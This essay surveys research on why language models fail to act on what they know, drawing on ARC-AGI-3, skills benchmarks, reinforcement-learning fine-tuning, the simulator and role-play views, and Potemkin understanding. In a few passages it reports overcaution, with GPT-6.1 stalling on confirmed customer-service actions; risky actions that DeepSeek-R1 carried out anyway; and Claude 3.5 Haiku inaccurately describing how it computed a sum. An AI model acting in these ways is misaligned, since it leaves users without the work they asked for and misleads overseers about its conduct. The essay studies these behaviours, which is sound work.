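A clearer test of general skill would use tasks that are new to the model and need no specialist knowledge. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes close. As *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it, the agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has seven numbered actions and a reset. It isn't given instructions, a goal or an explanation of what the actions do, so it has to learn the rules by acting and watching what changes.

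The rules a model infers may not hold for long. In one game, an agent cleared the first level by acting on the theory that it could push boxes, then failed the second because it relied on the same theory.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier system scored about 0.5% on the benchmark in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on games outside the public set, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It was tested in the Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it saves.

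The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, rather than measuring the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

This result makes the narrow version of the training-data explanation hard to maintain for current frontier models. If a model could act well only on tasks whose trajectories were in its training data, Astra should have failed at games it had never seen. The result is still consistent with a broader version, in which trajectories from many other tasks taught Astra the general skills of exploring, testing ideas and planning.

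The games provide less evidence about the knowing-doing gap itself, because the model starts without knowing the rules, so it has no knowledge to fail to apply. Astra had to work out the rules, and it wrote them down with its plans in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize observes that once frontier models understand a game's mechanics, they generally play about as efficiently as people do. Finding the rules therefore seems harder than following them in these games. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so this may not hold in messier settings.

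#### How much the harness contributed

Poor scores on ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026 weren't good evidence that models lacked trajectories in their training data either. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which deleted its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. It scored 38.3% with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), it scored 85.1% with a more elaborate harness that included a memory system.

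No training data changed between those runs. Sol already had much of the skill it needed, but had to work out the game again at every move. Astra scored as high as 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning, so much of what it lacked in the Standard harness was probably memory too. Scores in the Standard harness also rose, from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Most of that rise must come from the models, since the harness was the same.

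### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI hasn't published Astra's training data, so nobody outside the company can say where the improvement came from. A developer could use the 25 public games as a pattern for generating thousands of similar ones, much as Gandhi and colleagues generated terminal tasks. There is no evidence here that OpenAI did this, but if it did, the test games would be new to Astra only in their details, and the result would reflect training coverage more than it appears to.

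Scores on the public games are even harder to interpret. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after those games and may have been trained on material about them. Hiding a game's name doesn't fully solve this problem, because a model might still recognise the game from its appearance or behaviour.

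Singhal and colleagues note that technical reports mention the training stage that contains most agent data but rarely explain how developers build it. Without those details, the training-data explanation is too easy to defend, because its supporters can assume that the right trajectories were in the data whenever a model acts well and missing whenever it acts badly.

Researchers can avoid this by training open models on data they control. They could invent several games, train every model on the same written guide to all of them, and add trajectories for only half. They would then test how well each model explains and plays every game. If trajectories teach only the recorded tasks, the models should play those games better and the others no better than before, while explaining both equally well. If trajectories teach a general skill, the models should also get better at playing the games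 that had only a guide.

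## What narrows the gap

A remedy may raise a model's score by teaching it something new or by doing part of the task for it. Both are useful, but they mean that a higher score doesn't prove the model has become better at using what it already knew.

Remedies can act during training, through what the prompt contains, while the model reasons, or afterwards, when software takes over part of the task.

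### Practice with rewards

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a model practises a task and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it rewards. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the two smaller Gemma 2 models, 2B and 9B, on the button game in a loop:

1. The harness gives the model the instructions and the recent history of actions and rewards.
2. The model writes a short rationale and an action, using at most 256 tokens.
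3. The harness carries out the action and records the reward, with a penalty of 5 if it finds no valid action in the reply.
4. After 16 games of 50 presses, the training software makes replies that did better than usual more likely and the others less likely.

For each reply, the last step tries to increase this quantity:

min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*) − 0.05 × KL

Here *r* is the reply's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. *A*, the advantage, is the reward from that step to the end of the game, minus an estimate of what the model usually earns from there. If *A* is positive, making the reply more likely raises the objective until the reply is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it. The clip function sets this limit so that one batch of games can't change the model too much. KL measures how far the model has moved from the original.

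The reward doesn't depend on whether the rationale is correct, so if a bad argument comes before a lucky press, training makes both more likely.

Training lowered both models' regret, the reward lost compared with always pressing the best button. In the ten-button game, the 2B model tried about 40% of the buttons before training and about 52% after. With a bonus of 1 for each new button, it tried 70%. That bonus is at least as large as the best button's average reward, so it is close to an explicit instruction to try every button.

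Training also reduced copying. When one button appeared up to ten extra times in the history, the 2B model chose the most frequent button over a better one 70% of the time before training and 35% of the time after. It still copied often when the history contained many more repeats.

#### Tic-tac-toe

The same method produced larger gains in tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Gemma 2 2B's average return rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against an opponent that moved at random, and from −0.95 to 0 against Monte Carlo tree search, a strong program that simulates many possible games before each move.

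The paper describes the model's starting average of 0.15 as winning 15% of games, but it means that wins exceeded losses by 15 percentage points. When two players move at random, the one who goes first averages about 0.30, so if the model always went first, as in the paper's sample game, it began worse than a random player. An average of 0 against a program that never loses means a draw every time, the best possible result. However, the model trained against the same kinds of opponent it faced in the test, so it may have learned good replies to that program's usual moves rather than how to play well in general.

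The model performed well only when the prompt listed the legal moves. Its return after training was 0.75 with the list and 0.45 without it. The prompt already showed the board as nine digits, with a zero for each empty square, so the list only saved the model from having to work out the legal moves.

#### Did practice narrow the gap?

Schmied and colleagues say that fine-tuning narrowed the gap, but they never repeated their paired test after training. They ran that test only on the 27B model and fine-tuned only the 2B and 9B models, which had struggled to calculate the UCB values. The fine-tuned models' better play could therefore reflect new knowledge, better use of old knowledge, or both.

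Wang and colleagues did run the bandit test after training, but their models rarely showed the right knowledge. Their results on scientific papers are more suggestive. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training PaperGuide to draft a plan and follow it cut tool calls by 31.3% but raised the share of correct answers by only about 1.5%.

### Copying an expert

Schmied and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 on 32,000 games played using the UCB rule, which contained about 1.6 million decisions. One version of the data contained only the button presses, while the other also included the calculations. After training on either version, the model did about as well as UCB.

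The version without calculations is more interesting because the model gained procedural knowledge without being told the rule. It learned to act like UCB only from examples of UCB's choices.

The written calculations also avoid the comparison that the 27B model got wrong. They record that some buttons remain untried and therefore select the next one, rather than assigning untried buttons an infinite value.

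Imitation adds knowledge of how to act, at least in this game, but it needs an expert to copy. Here the expert is UCB, a formula that can produce millions of examples with very little computation. No such formula exists for most office work.

### Written procedures

Developers can also give an agent the procedure in writing. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples, which the agent can open when a task calls for it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested human-written skills on 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist more than an hour. The skills covered types of problem rather than giving the answers to particular tasks, and the agent had to decide which ones to open.

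The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, with and without skills. On average, skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gains varied widely, as these examples show:

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% |
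| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% |

With skills, MiniMax M2.7 did slightly better than the stronger GLM 5.1 did without them. The gain from skills also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18 points in Claude Code but only 11 in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

The average gain is probably larger than skills would produce in ordinary work, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks for the benchmark if skills made no measurable difference on them.

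#### New knowledge or a reminder?

Much of the benefit seems to come from new knowledge. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, which Li and colleagues attribute to thinner coverage of specialised scientific methods in training data. On one task about detecting network intrusions, none of the 54 attempts passed without skills and 44 passed with them, which suggests that the models lacked something specific. In the tasks that improved most, the skills often supplied good default settings, quirks of the data, or the exact file format the test checked.

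Three of the agents also wrote their own skills before starting, and their pass rates fell 8 to 12 points below the rate without any skills. If they had needed only a reminder of what they already knew, writing the skills should have helped. Some of their files contained errors stated with confidence, which suggests the agents lacked knowledge. But the agents also failed to find some of the files, and writing them took effort away from the task. In NetHack, Claude Opus 5.5 improved with rules it wrote itself, but it wrote them after seeing how its earlier games had gone.

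#### Failures with the procedure at hand

Agents usually opened the relevant skill, so many of the remaining failures came after they had read it. Some agents acknowledged the instructions but then did not use them, which is close to a knowing-doing gap. Other failures came from the skill itself, which prescribed a needlessly heavy method, replaced a better approach that the agent would otherwise have used, or recommended software that the agent couldn't debug.

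Thirteen of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skills, but this is weak evidence that skills hurt performance. The largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, amounts to four fewer successes in 54 attempts.

Standard-length skills came with a gain of 21.5 points, and the most comprehensive ones with a gain of 0.7. Li and colleagues recommend short, focused skills. The advice is sensible, but the comparison is between different tasks, and the longest skills may belong to tasks that are harder to help with.

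An agent at work may have hundreds of skills to choose from and memories of earlier jobs. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence comes from tests where someone has already picked the right skill and the agent has no memory. It proposes tests that include a large choice of skills and memories of earlier jobs, but doesn't yet have results.

#### Checklists

One way to narrow the gap is to give the agent a checklist of what to consider, without the answers. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* tested this by adding a list of factual questions about the situation to the prompt before asking for the next action. Across 2,783 states from realistic tasks, the list raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the system. Even supplying the correct answers to all the questions added at most 10.1 points, and only 1.3 for GPT-6.1.

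Giving four of the stronger systems their own earlier answers corrected 25–34% of the wrong actions that had followed a correct reading. But it also made 2–4% of the right decisions wrong, and because right decisions were about five times as common as those wrong actions, the net gain was small.

### Reasoning before acting

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing a rationale gives it more computation before it chooses, and puts intermediate results into the text, where the model can reuse them. If a model writes that leaving the first dungeon level ends the game, that fact is in its context when it picks a move. The rationale brings in no outside information, so any improvement has to come from what the model already had.

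Schmied and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned without rationales barely matched the same model writing rationales without fine-tuning. When they raised the limit from 256 to 512 tokens per step during fine-tuning, the 2B model performed as well as the fine-tuned 9B model. This takes a lot of computation, since at 500 tokens a step, one game of 50 presses can take 25,000 tokens.

Larger models also benefit from reasoning. It nearly eliminated qwen3-235b's directional gap on tasks that always need tools, and Okcu and colleagues found that the belief-action gap in the maze shrank as the model reasoned. But DeepSeek-R1 kept a large gap on the tool tasks despite its reasoning, and it often carried out actions it could identify as risky.

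*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* reports 141 states that seem hard to get right however well a model reads them. In each one, the 14 most accurate systems that answer without reasoning all read the facts correctly but chose wrongly. If their errors were unrelated, there should have been no such states. By reasoning before it answered, GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of them, well below its 88% across the whole benchmark.

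On customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1 was the least accurate of the six strongest systems, at 70.9%. When the right step was to use a tool, often to make a change that the customer had just confirmed, it wrote back to the customer instead in 16.7% of cases and looked something up again in another 5.3%. Four systems that answered without reasoning wrote back instead 2.8–7.0% of the time. A company might welcome some of this caution, but the benchmark counts it as error. These results show that more deliberation can delay an action as well as improve it.

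Editing a model's internal activations has worked less well so far. The medical study *Interpretability without actionability* found a signal in Qwen 2.5 7B that partly predicted which hazards the model would miss, but methods that intervened on its internals couldn't correct the errors.

### Letting software do part of the task

The harness can also make a difficult choice for the model. Schmied and colleagues compared seven ways of getting Gemma 2 to explore. The simplest and most effective method made the model press every button once before it could choose freely. In the ten-button game, this almost closed the 27B model's gap to UCB.

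This result greatly narrows the claim that the model couldn't act on what it knew. The model made all its greedy errors in the paired test while a button was still untried. Pressing every button first removes those errors, and the model then made good use of the rewards it had seen. It failed to apply one rule, to try new buttons first, rather than failing to act on its knowledge in general.

That failure was still real. The harness tries every button for the model, which doesn't teach the model to follow the rule itself. The model also receives a reward for each button, and this new information makes its later choices easier. Schmied and colleagues conclude that their models choose well when they have enough information but are poor at seeking it. This explanation fits the evidence better than a general inability to act.

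Nearly matching UCB over only 50 presses is also a modest achievement. In the 20-button game, the 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB without any help, because UCB uses so many of its presses to explore.

#### Applying the rules in code

Software can also take over the step from facts to action. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* uses artificial states in which four ordered rules determine the right action. The researchers asked each system about the facts, then either added its answers to the prompt or had code apply the rules to them.

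| System | No help | Own answers in the prompt | Code applies the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Clef | 59.3% | 74.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.4% | 76.7% | 96.5% |

Clef had everything it needed to choose correctly in every state, but without help it chose correctly only 59% of the time. The code stopped Clef from acting on irrelevant facts and from applying the rules in the wrong order, but added no facts about the situation.

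Code can't correct a misreading, however. GPT-6.1 got 114 facts wrong across the 1,200 states, and a program would apply the rules to those wrong facts. This approach also requires someone to write down all the rules, which is rarely possible in a household or a customer-service conversation.

#### Programs that the model writes

When the model writes a program for the procedure, an interpreter (the software that runs programs) can carry out every step, so small errors don't compound. A correct program solves a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi every time, and it is no harder to write for 15 disks than for five. The interpreter also does exact arithmetic, compares numbers correctly, keeps track of the state, and doesn't stop early.

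Writing a program adds no knowledge of the task, so any mistake in the model's understanding goes into the program. GPT-5.6 Sol's route-finding program in NetHack never treated an open door as passable, and GPT-5.5's chess program chose opening moves before it ran its safety checks. Such a bug recurs whenever the program reaches the same situation, while a mistake made by hand may spoil only one move.

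The model also has to run the program when it is needed. GPT-5.6 Luna saved notes and tools for chess but almost never used them on moves where they were relevant. An interpreter therefore closes the gap between describing a procedure and carrying out its steps, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses the procedure when it applies.

### Newer and larger models

There appears to be no published series that runs the same paired test on successive generations of a model. The closest substitute is *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, which gave 18 current systems the same states. These are the results for four general-purpose models:

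| Model | States with every fact right | Wrong action in those states |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 94.3% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.8% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.8% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0% | 37.4% |

The stronger models have smaller gaps, but the table can't show why. Qwen3.8-27B is newer than Qwen3.5-9B and three times as large. GPT-6.1 reasoned before it answered, while the researchers switched reasoning off in the other three models.

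Age and size can't fully explain the gap, because further training can widen it. SimpleJev-27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B adapted for choosing between options, acted wrongly in 36.4% of the states where it had every fact right. That is almost twice the original model's rate, although some of the errors may come from long states that its server couldn't process.

*SkillsBench* allows one comparison between successive versions of a model in the same harness, though it tests the use of a supplied procedure rather than knowledge and action separately. Without skills (the written procedures), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 45.7% of the time in OpenHands, compared with 42.1% for Opus 4.7. With skills, they passed 54.1% and 53.1% of the time. The newer model did slightly better without skills but gained less from them, improving by 8.4 percentage points compared with 11.0 for Opus 4.7.

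## What the gap says about whether a model that can simulate an agent is one

A language model can write a convincing account of how an expert NetHack player thinks, including what that player would do next. Does it then have the expert's competence?

Whether a model that can simulate an agent is one depends on what the model is writing. In BALROG, a model moves by writing a word such as "north", so a model that could write an expert's next move in every position would score like an expert, whether or not its play was called a simulation. A model can imitate an expert's general remarks about NetHack well and still play badly. The remarks are much easier to write than the moves, because players have published many of them and they don't depend on the current position.

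### Simulators and role-play

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus describes models such as GPT-3 as simulators. A model that predicts the next token can generate text by repeatedly picking a token from its predictions and adding it to the text. Each new token continues whatever the text describes, such as a conversation or a chess game. janus calls the people and processes in the text simulacra, and they may have goals and skills that the model itself doesn't have.

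The essay compares the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, so the exam tests the student, not the laws. Similarly, a test of GPT-3 measures the character that the prompt sets up, and another prompt might set up a more capable one. On this view, BALROG's quiz sets up a character like the author of a NetHack guide, while its game prompt sets up a player who may never have read one.

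Competence depends on the model as well as the prompt. According to janus, a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of its own power. A simulated player can't reliably choose better moves than the model can compute. If no prompt leads to good play, the model probably can't simulate a good player.

A supporter of the simulator view can always blame a failure on the wrong prompt, because nobody can try every prompt. The view is more useful when it yields a prediction, for example that a model will play better if the prompt asks for better play without adding facts. Schmied and colleagues tried something close to this when they told Gemma 2 in strong language to follow UCB and prioritise untried buttons, but it made little difference.

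Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply a similar idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They suggest that a chatbot plays a part, much like an improvising actor, and keeps many possible characters open until the conversation rules some out. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which one player has to guess the object another is thinking of.

A chatbot can play someone who has an object in mind without having chosen one. When a user asks it to think of an object for them to guess, it gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object.

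This is a difference in competence, because a player with no object in mind may give answers that no single object fits. It is also easy to fix. Shanahan and colleagues note that the chatbot could record an object in notes hidden from the user. Some abilities depend on keeping a state, and a harness can give the model somewhere to keep it.

Role-play can also have real consequences. Shanahan and colleagues observe that if a chatbot controls an email or bank account, a user who loses money to it will take little comfort in learning that it was only playing a part. Similarly, an agent playing a careful administrator can delete real files by mistake.

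Both works are mainly about models trained only to predict text. janus reasons that such a model has no incentive to care about the results of its output, because its training doesn't score those results. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning does score them, and Shanahan and colleagues accept that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down after such training, although they still find role-play a useful description. The simulator view therefore probably fits GPT-3 better than a 2026 agent trained on tasks with reinforcement learning.

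### Ryle's chess player

Philosophers debated a human version of this question long before language models existed. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), Gilbert Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player can recite them all from memory but still plays badly because he can't apply them.

Ryle argued that knowing how to do something can't consist of knowing facts about it. Suppose that a NetHack player knows two facts:

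1. Leaving the first level by its up staircase ends the game.
2. This is the first level, and this is its up staircase.

The player still has to combine facts 1 and 2. Adding a third statement, that a player who knows both facts should stay off the stairs, wouldn't remove the problem, because the player would still have to recognise that the statement applies now and act on it. A fourth statement about how to apply the third would have the same problem. If applying a fact always required knowing another one, the player could never act, so the ability to apply a fact can't just be knowledge of a further fact.

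The JEV results in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* resemble Ryle's example. JEV had the rules and every fact it needed, but it often chose wrongly until code applied the rules to JEV's own answers. The code did this step for JEV instead of giving it another statement to consider. Statements can still help a great deal, since JEV did almost as well when the researchers simply put its answers in the prompt.

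Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view in *Knowing How* (2001). They hold that a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows of some way of riding that it is a way for them to ride. The person must also grasp that way practically, as something to do, rather than only as a description. A spectator who points at a cyclist and says "that is a way to ride" may know the same fact without grasping the way of riding practically.

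Stanley and Williamson reply to Ryle that using a fact doesn't require a separate act of considering it. People turn a doorknob because they know that turning it opens the door, usually without thinking about that fact, so Ryle's regress never starts. They also distinguish knowing how to do something from being able to do it, since a pianist who has lost both arms still knows how to play.

Both sides can accept that GPT-4o knew the fact about the staircase. Ryle could compare GPT-4o to the poor chess player, but he thought of know-how as a general tendency, and a few deaths aren't enough to show what GPT-4o tends to do. Stanley and Williamson could say that GPT-4o grasped the fact only as a description, or that it knew how to avoid the death but something prevented it from using that knowledge.

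If the only sign that a model has a practical grasp of a fact is that it acts on the fact, the idea of a practical grasp names the gap without explaining it. To explain the gap, researchers would need independent evidence of that grasp, such as a difference inside the model that predicts when it will act.

In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington treat knowing a fact as a kind of know-how, reversing the usual order. They say that knowing a fact includes knowing how to represent it and how to use that representation to guide action when needed. They developed the account for animals and people and leave cases such as scientific theories for later work. If it applied to language models, a model that could recite the staircase rule but never use it in play wouldn't fully know the rule, so the knowing-doing gap would be a gap within its knowledge.

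The dispute is therefore partly about which states should count as "knowing". A developer can't use it to determine whether GPT-4o needs a reminder, more practice or a different harness.

### Three readings of the gap

van Duijn and colleagues separate three possible explanations that do bear on that choice. The model may lack the ability. It may have the ability but not call on it unless something in the prompt leads it to. Or it may represent the relevant information without that information being connected to its choice of action. They propose these for games in which a model has to work out what other players believe, but the same explanations apply to other tasks.

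| Reading | What it predicts | An earlier result that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ability absent | Reminders don't help, but new information or practice does | Agents that wrote their own skills before a task did worse than agents with none |
| Ability not called on | A reminder that adds no facts helps | Agents behaved safely far more often when a second copy of the model reviewed each action |
| Information not connected to action | The model acts wrongly even with the fact in front of it | Gemma 2 gave untried buttons infinite value, then pressed green |

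The readings also have different implications for simulation. If the model has the ability but the prompt failed to elicit it, the model can simulate a competent agent. If it lacks the ability, it can simulate only what such an agent says.

Correct answers don't rule out a missing ability, because a question may require less than the task does. In the stock-ordering simulation, Claude Sonnet 5 named the congestion at the port but still relied on the goods delayed by it. A reminder about the congestion would have given it no new information.

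There is good evidence that models sometimes fail to use an ability they have. Van Duijn and colleagues point to games in which models play better when first prompted to consider the other player's beliefs. They suggest that models use such knowledge only when the situation looks like a problem about beliefs.

A standard test of this kind is a story in which Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves, and someone moves it to a green one. The correct answer is that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know about the move. When researchers change the story so that the character's belief is true, models sometimes still answer as if it were false. The story's familiar form seems to trigger the usual answer even when it doesn't apply. Relying on how a problem looks could explain both why models use a rule where it doesn't belong and why they fail to use it where it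 does.

However, a cue isn't always enough. The models that overate in BALROG did so even though their prompt advised against it, which suggests that they needed more than a reminder.

Such failures could occur because a model has information that isn't connected to its actions, but this explanation is the hardest to establish. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, some models read the altered customer-service records perfectly but often failed to switch actions. Even these models may have worked out the facts only when asked.

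Van Duijn and colleagues propose settling the matter by changing a model's represented beliefs while it plays Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They know of no study that has done this.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

The gap also appears in tasks that consist entirely of text. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme. The model then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that the word didn't fit.

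Potemkin understanding is named after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. An exam can test a person's understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. The researchers use the term "keystone" for a set of questions that only a person who understands the concept would answer correctly. A model has Potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone and still misapplies the concept.

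"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" used a definition as the keystone for each of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to judge whether examples fitted a concept, produce an example under set conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

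In a separate test, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a new conversation whether the output was an example of that concept. The last column shows how often the models' answers contradicted their earlier output.

| Model | Judging wrong | Producing wrong | Editing wrong | Self-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
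| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

The paper's own figures for judging and self-contradiction are twice as high because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1. Its headline rate of 0.55 for judging therefore means models got about 27% of the yes-or-no questions wrong.

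Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect conflicting ideas of the same concept inside a model. Their results for individual models don't fit this conclusion well. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself but misapplied concepts about as often as most of the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself often but made the fewest mistakes in producing and editing examples. R1 seems to have combined correct definitions with a consistent but wrong way of applying them.

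The assumption about people is also doubtful. The researchers treat a correct definition as proof that a person can use the concept, and they checked whether their tasks were too hard for people only by looking at examples. Many people can say that a Shakespearean sonnet has 14 lines of iambic pentameter with a set rhyme scheme but couldn't write one, because that requires controlling the stress of every syllable. The assumption is safer for judging examples of a concept, where the models made fewer errors than in most of the other tests.

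Giving a definition might be too easy a test, so the researchers also required a model to judge several examples correctly before they credited it with understanding a concept. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on further examples, so the weakness isn't limited to models that had memorised a definition.

An automatic test in the same paper covered a wider range of subjects. After a model answered an exam question correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. Its grades disagreed with the expected ones about 31% of the time, which the paper doubles to give a score of 0.62. The paper calls this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes.

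In one example, one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. The model applied the concept correctly when it answered that the two people were third cousins, but then it didn't judge that answer correct. The test also asked models for slightly wrong answers, to catch graders that approve everything. If a model accidentally wrote a right answer instead, marking it correct would count as a misunderstanding, so the figure isn't strictly a lower bound.

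### Writing what it can't answer questions about

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found that models were better at producing text than at answering questions about it. The researchers noted that people usually need to understand expert work before they can produce it. They suspected that generative models don't, because developers train them directly to reproduce such work.

"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarising and common-sense questions. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response and crowd workers judged it. In the other, it chose the right response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing but did worse than them at choosing, and on 7 of them both models did.

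When GPT-4 had to choose the correct summary of a news article, it was right every time if the wrong summaries were on a different subject, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high.

The researchers also asked the models questions about text the models had just written. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, but then said the friends had sketched only one design. People answered such questions about the models' text more accurately than the models did.

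For part of the human comparison, the researchers assumed, without testing it, that people could write their own passages and answer questions about them almost perfectly. The image tests are even weaker evidence of a gap within one model, because Midjourney made the images and separate systems answered the questions. The paper also cites studies in which models find and correct mistakes in their own writing, so models don't entirely lack the ability to check it.

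This seems to be the opposite of Potemkin understanding, where a model describes a concept better than it produces examples, but both may reflect a gap between writing plausible text and meeting exact requirements, rather than between knowing and doing. Models do well at definitions and short stories, which are familiar kinds of writing with many acceptable versions. They do worse at fitting a rhyme scheme or rejecting a subtly wrong summary, because these tasks set an exact requirement in a particular case. *The Generative AI Paradox* offers a related explanation, that models learn to imitate a medium written by many authors and put its general features ahead of the details.

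Neither study provides much evidence about current systems. The newest model in either dates from early 2025, and the older study's GPT-4 results are all from 2023.

### Doing a sum one way and describing another

A model can also do a task correctly but describe a method it didn't use. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the total. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

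van Duijn and colleagues cite a similar result by Nikankin and colleagues, who found models doing arithmetic with many small rules of thumb, each for a narrow pattern of numbers, rather than one general algorithm.

A model's ability to carry out a task need not depend on its ability to describe how. Haiku's answer was correct, but it didn't use the method it described. It probably learned the school method from texts that explain addition, and learned its own method because that helped it predict the results of sums. Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 only on UCB's button presses, and it learned to play like UCB without any description.

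So a correct explanation is poor evidence of how a model gets its answers, and a wrong one doesn't prove the model can't do the task. Explanations can still help a model act. Haiku's explanation was wrong about what it had done, but it was good as instructions, which a model can follow by writing out the addition column by column. The example therefore doesn't support Zhang's stronger claim that explaining and executing run on separate pathways. The tracing also has limits, because it relies on a simplified stand-in for the model that may miss part of the computation.

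Some self-descriptions are connected to what happens inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It predicted its behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that it had some information about itself that an observer lacked. But in another experiment they describe, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

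### Do people show the same gap?

A knowing-doing gap can't by itself show that models lack a kind of knowledge that people have, because people also fail to act on what they know. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that many people know the rules of chess but few can play several moves ahead in their heads. People also misdescribe their own methods. In a well-known 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory rather than by observing what caused it. Haiku's account of how it adds looks much the same.

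Linguists and psychologists distinguish in such cases between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows under particular conditions. A child may fail the chocolate test because the question is confusing, even though she understands that Maxi has a false belief. A model may also fail it because it can't answer in the required format, even though it gives the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

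The distinction is useful only if some results could count against competence. Otherwise, anyone could blame any failure on poor conditions. A reasonable test is whether the failure disappears when researchers remove an obstacle without doing the difficult part of the task for the model. Letting GPT-4o write a rationale before each NetHack move would meet that condition, since GPT-4o would write all of it. Making Gemma 2 press every button once doesn't, because deciding to try new buttons was what Gemma 2 got wrong.

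A tired person who knows the way home makes scattered slips, whereas Gemma 2 kept breaking the same rule. People also change after a mistake in a way that a model with fixed weights doesn't. A beginner who loses a NetHack game by climbing the first staircase will probably remember it next time. GPT-4o began each game with no memory of the last, so it could lose the same way every time. A harness can save notes between games, but later runs of Claude Opus 5.5 still sometimes skipped a check on prayer that the model had written down after an earlier death.

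Comparisons between people and models are often unfair to one or the other. Van Duijn and colleagues note that people in experiments may get instructions and practice rounds while models get neither. They warn against attributing human abilities to a model too easily, and also against dismissing an ability because the model achieves it in an unfamiliar way. Access to notes also affects whether a comparison is fair. Someone who works out a chess position on paper is still playing chess, so a person with a notebook is better compared with an agent that keeps a log than with a model that must rely on its prompt.
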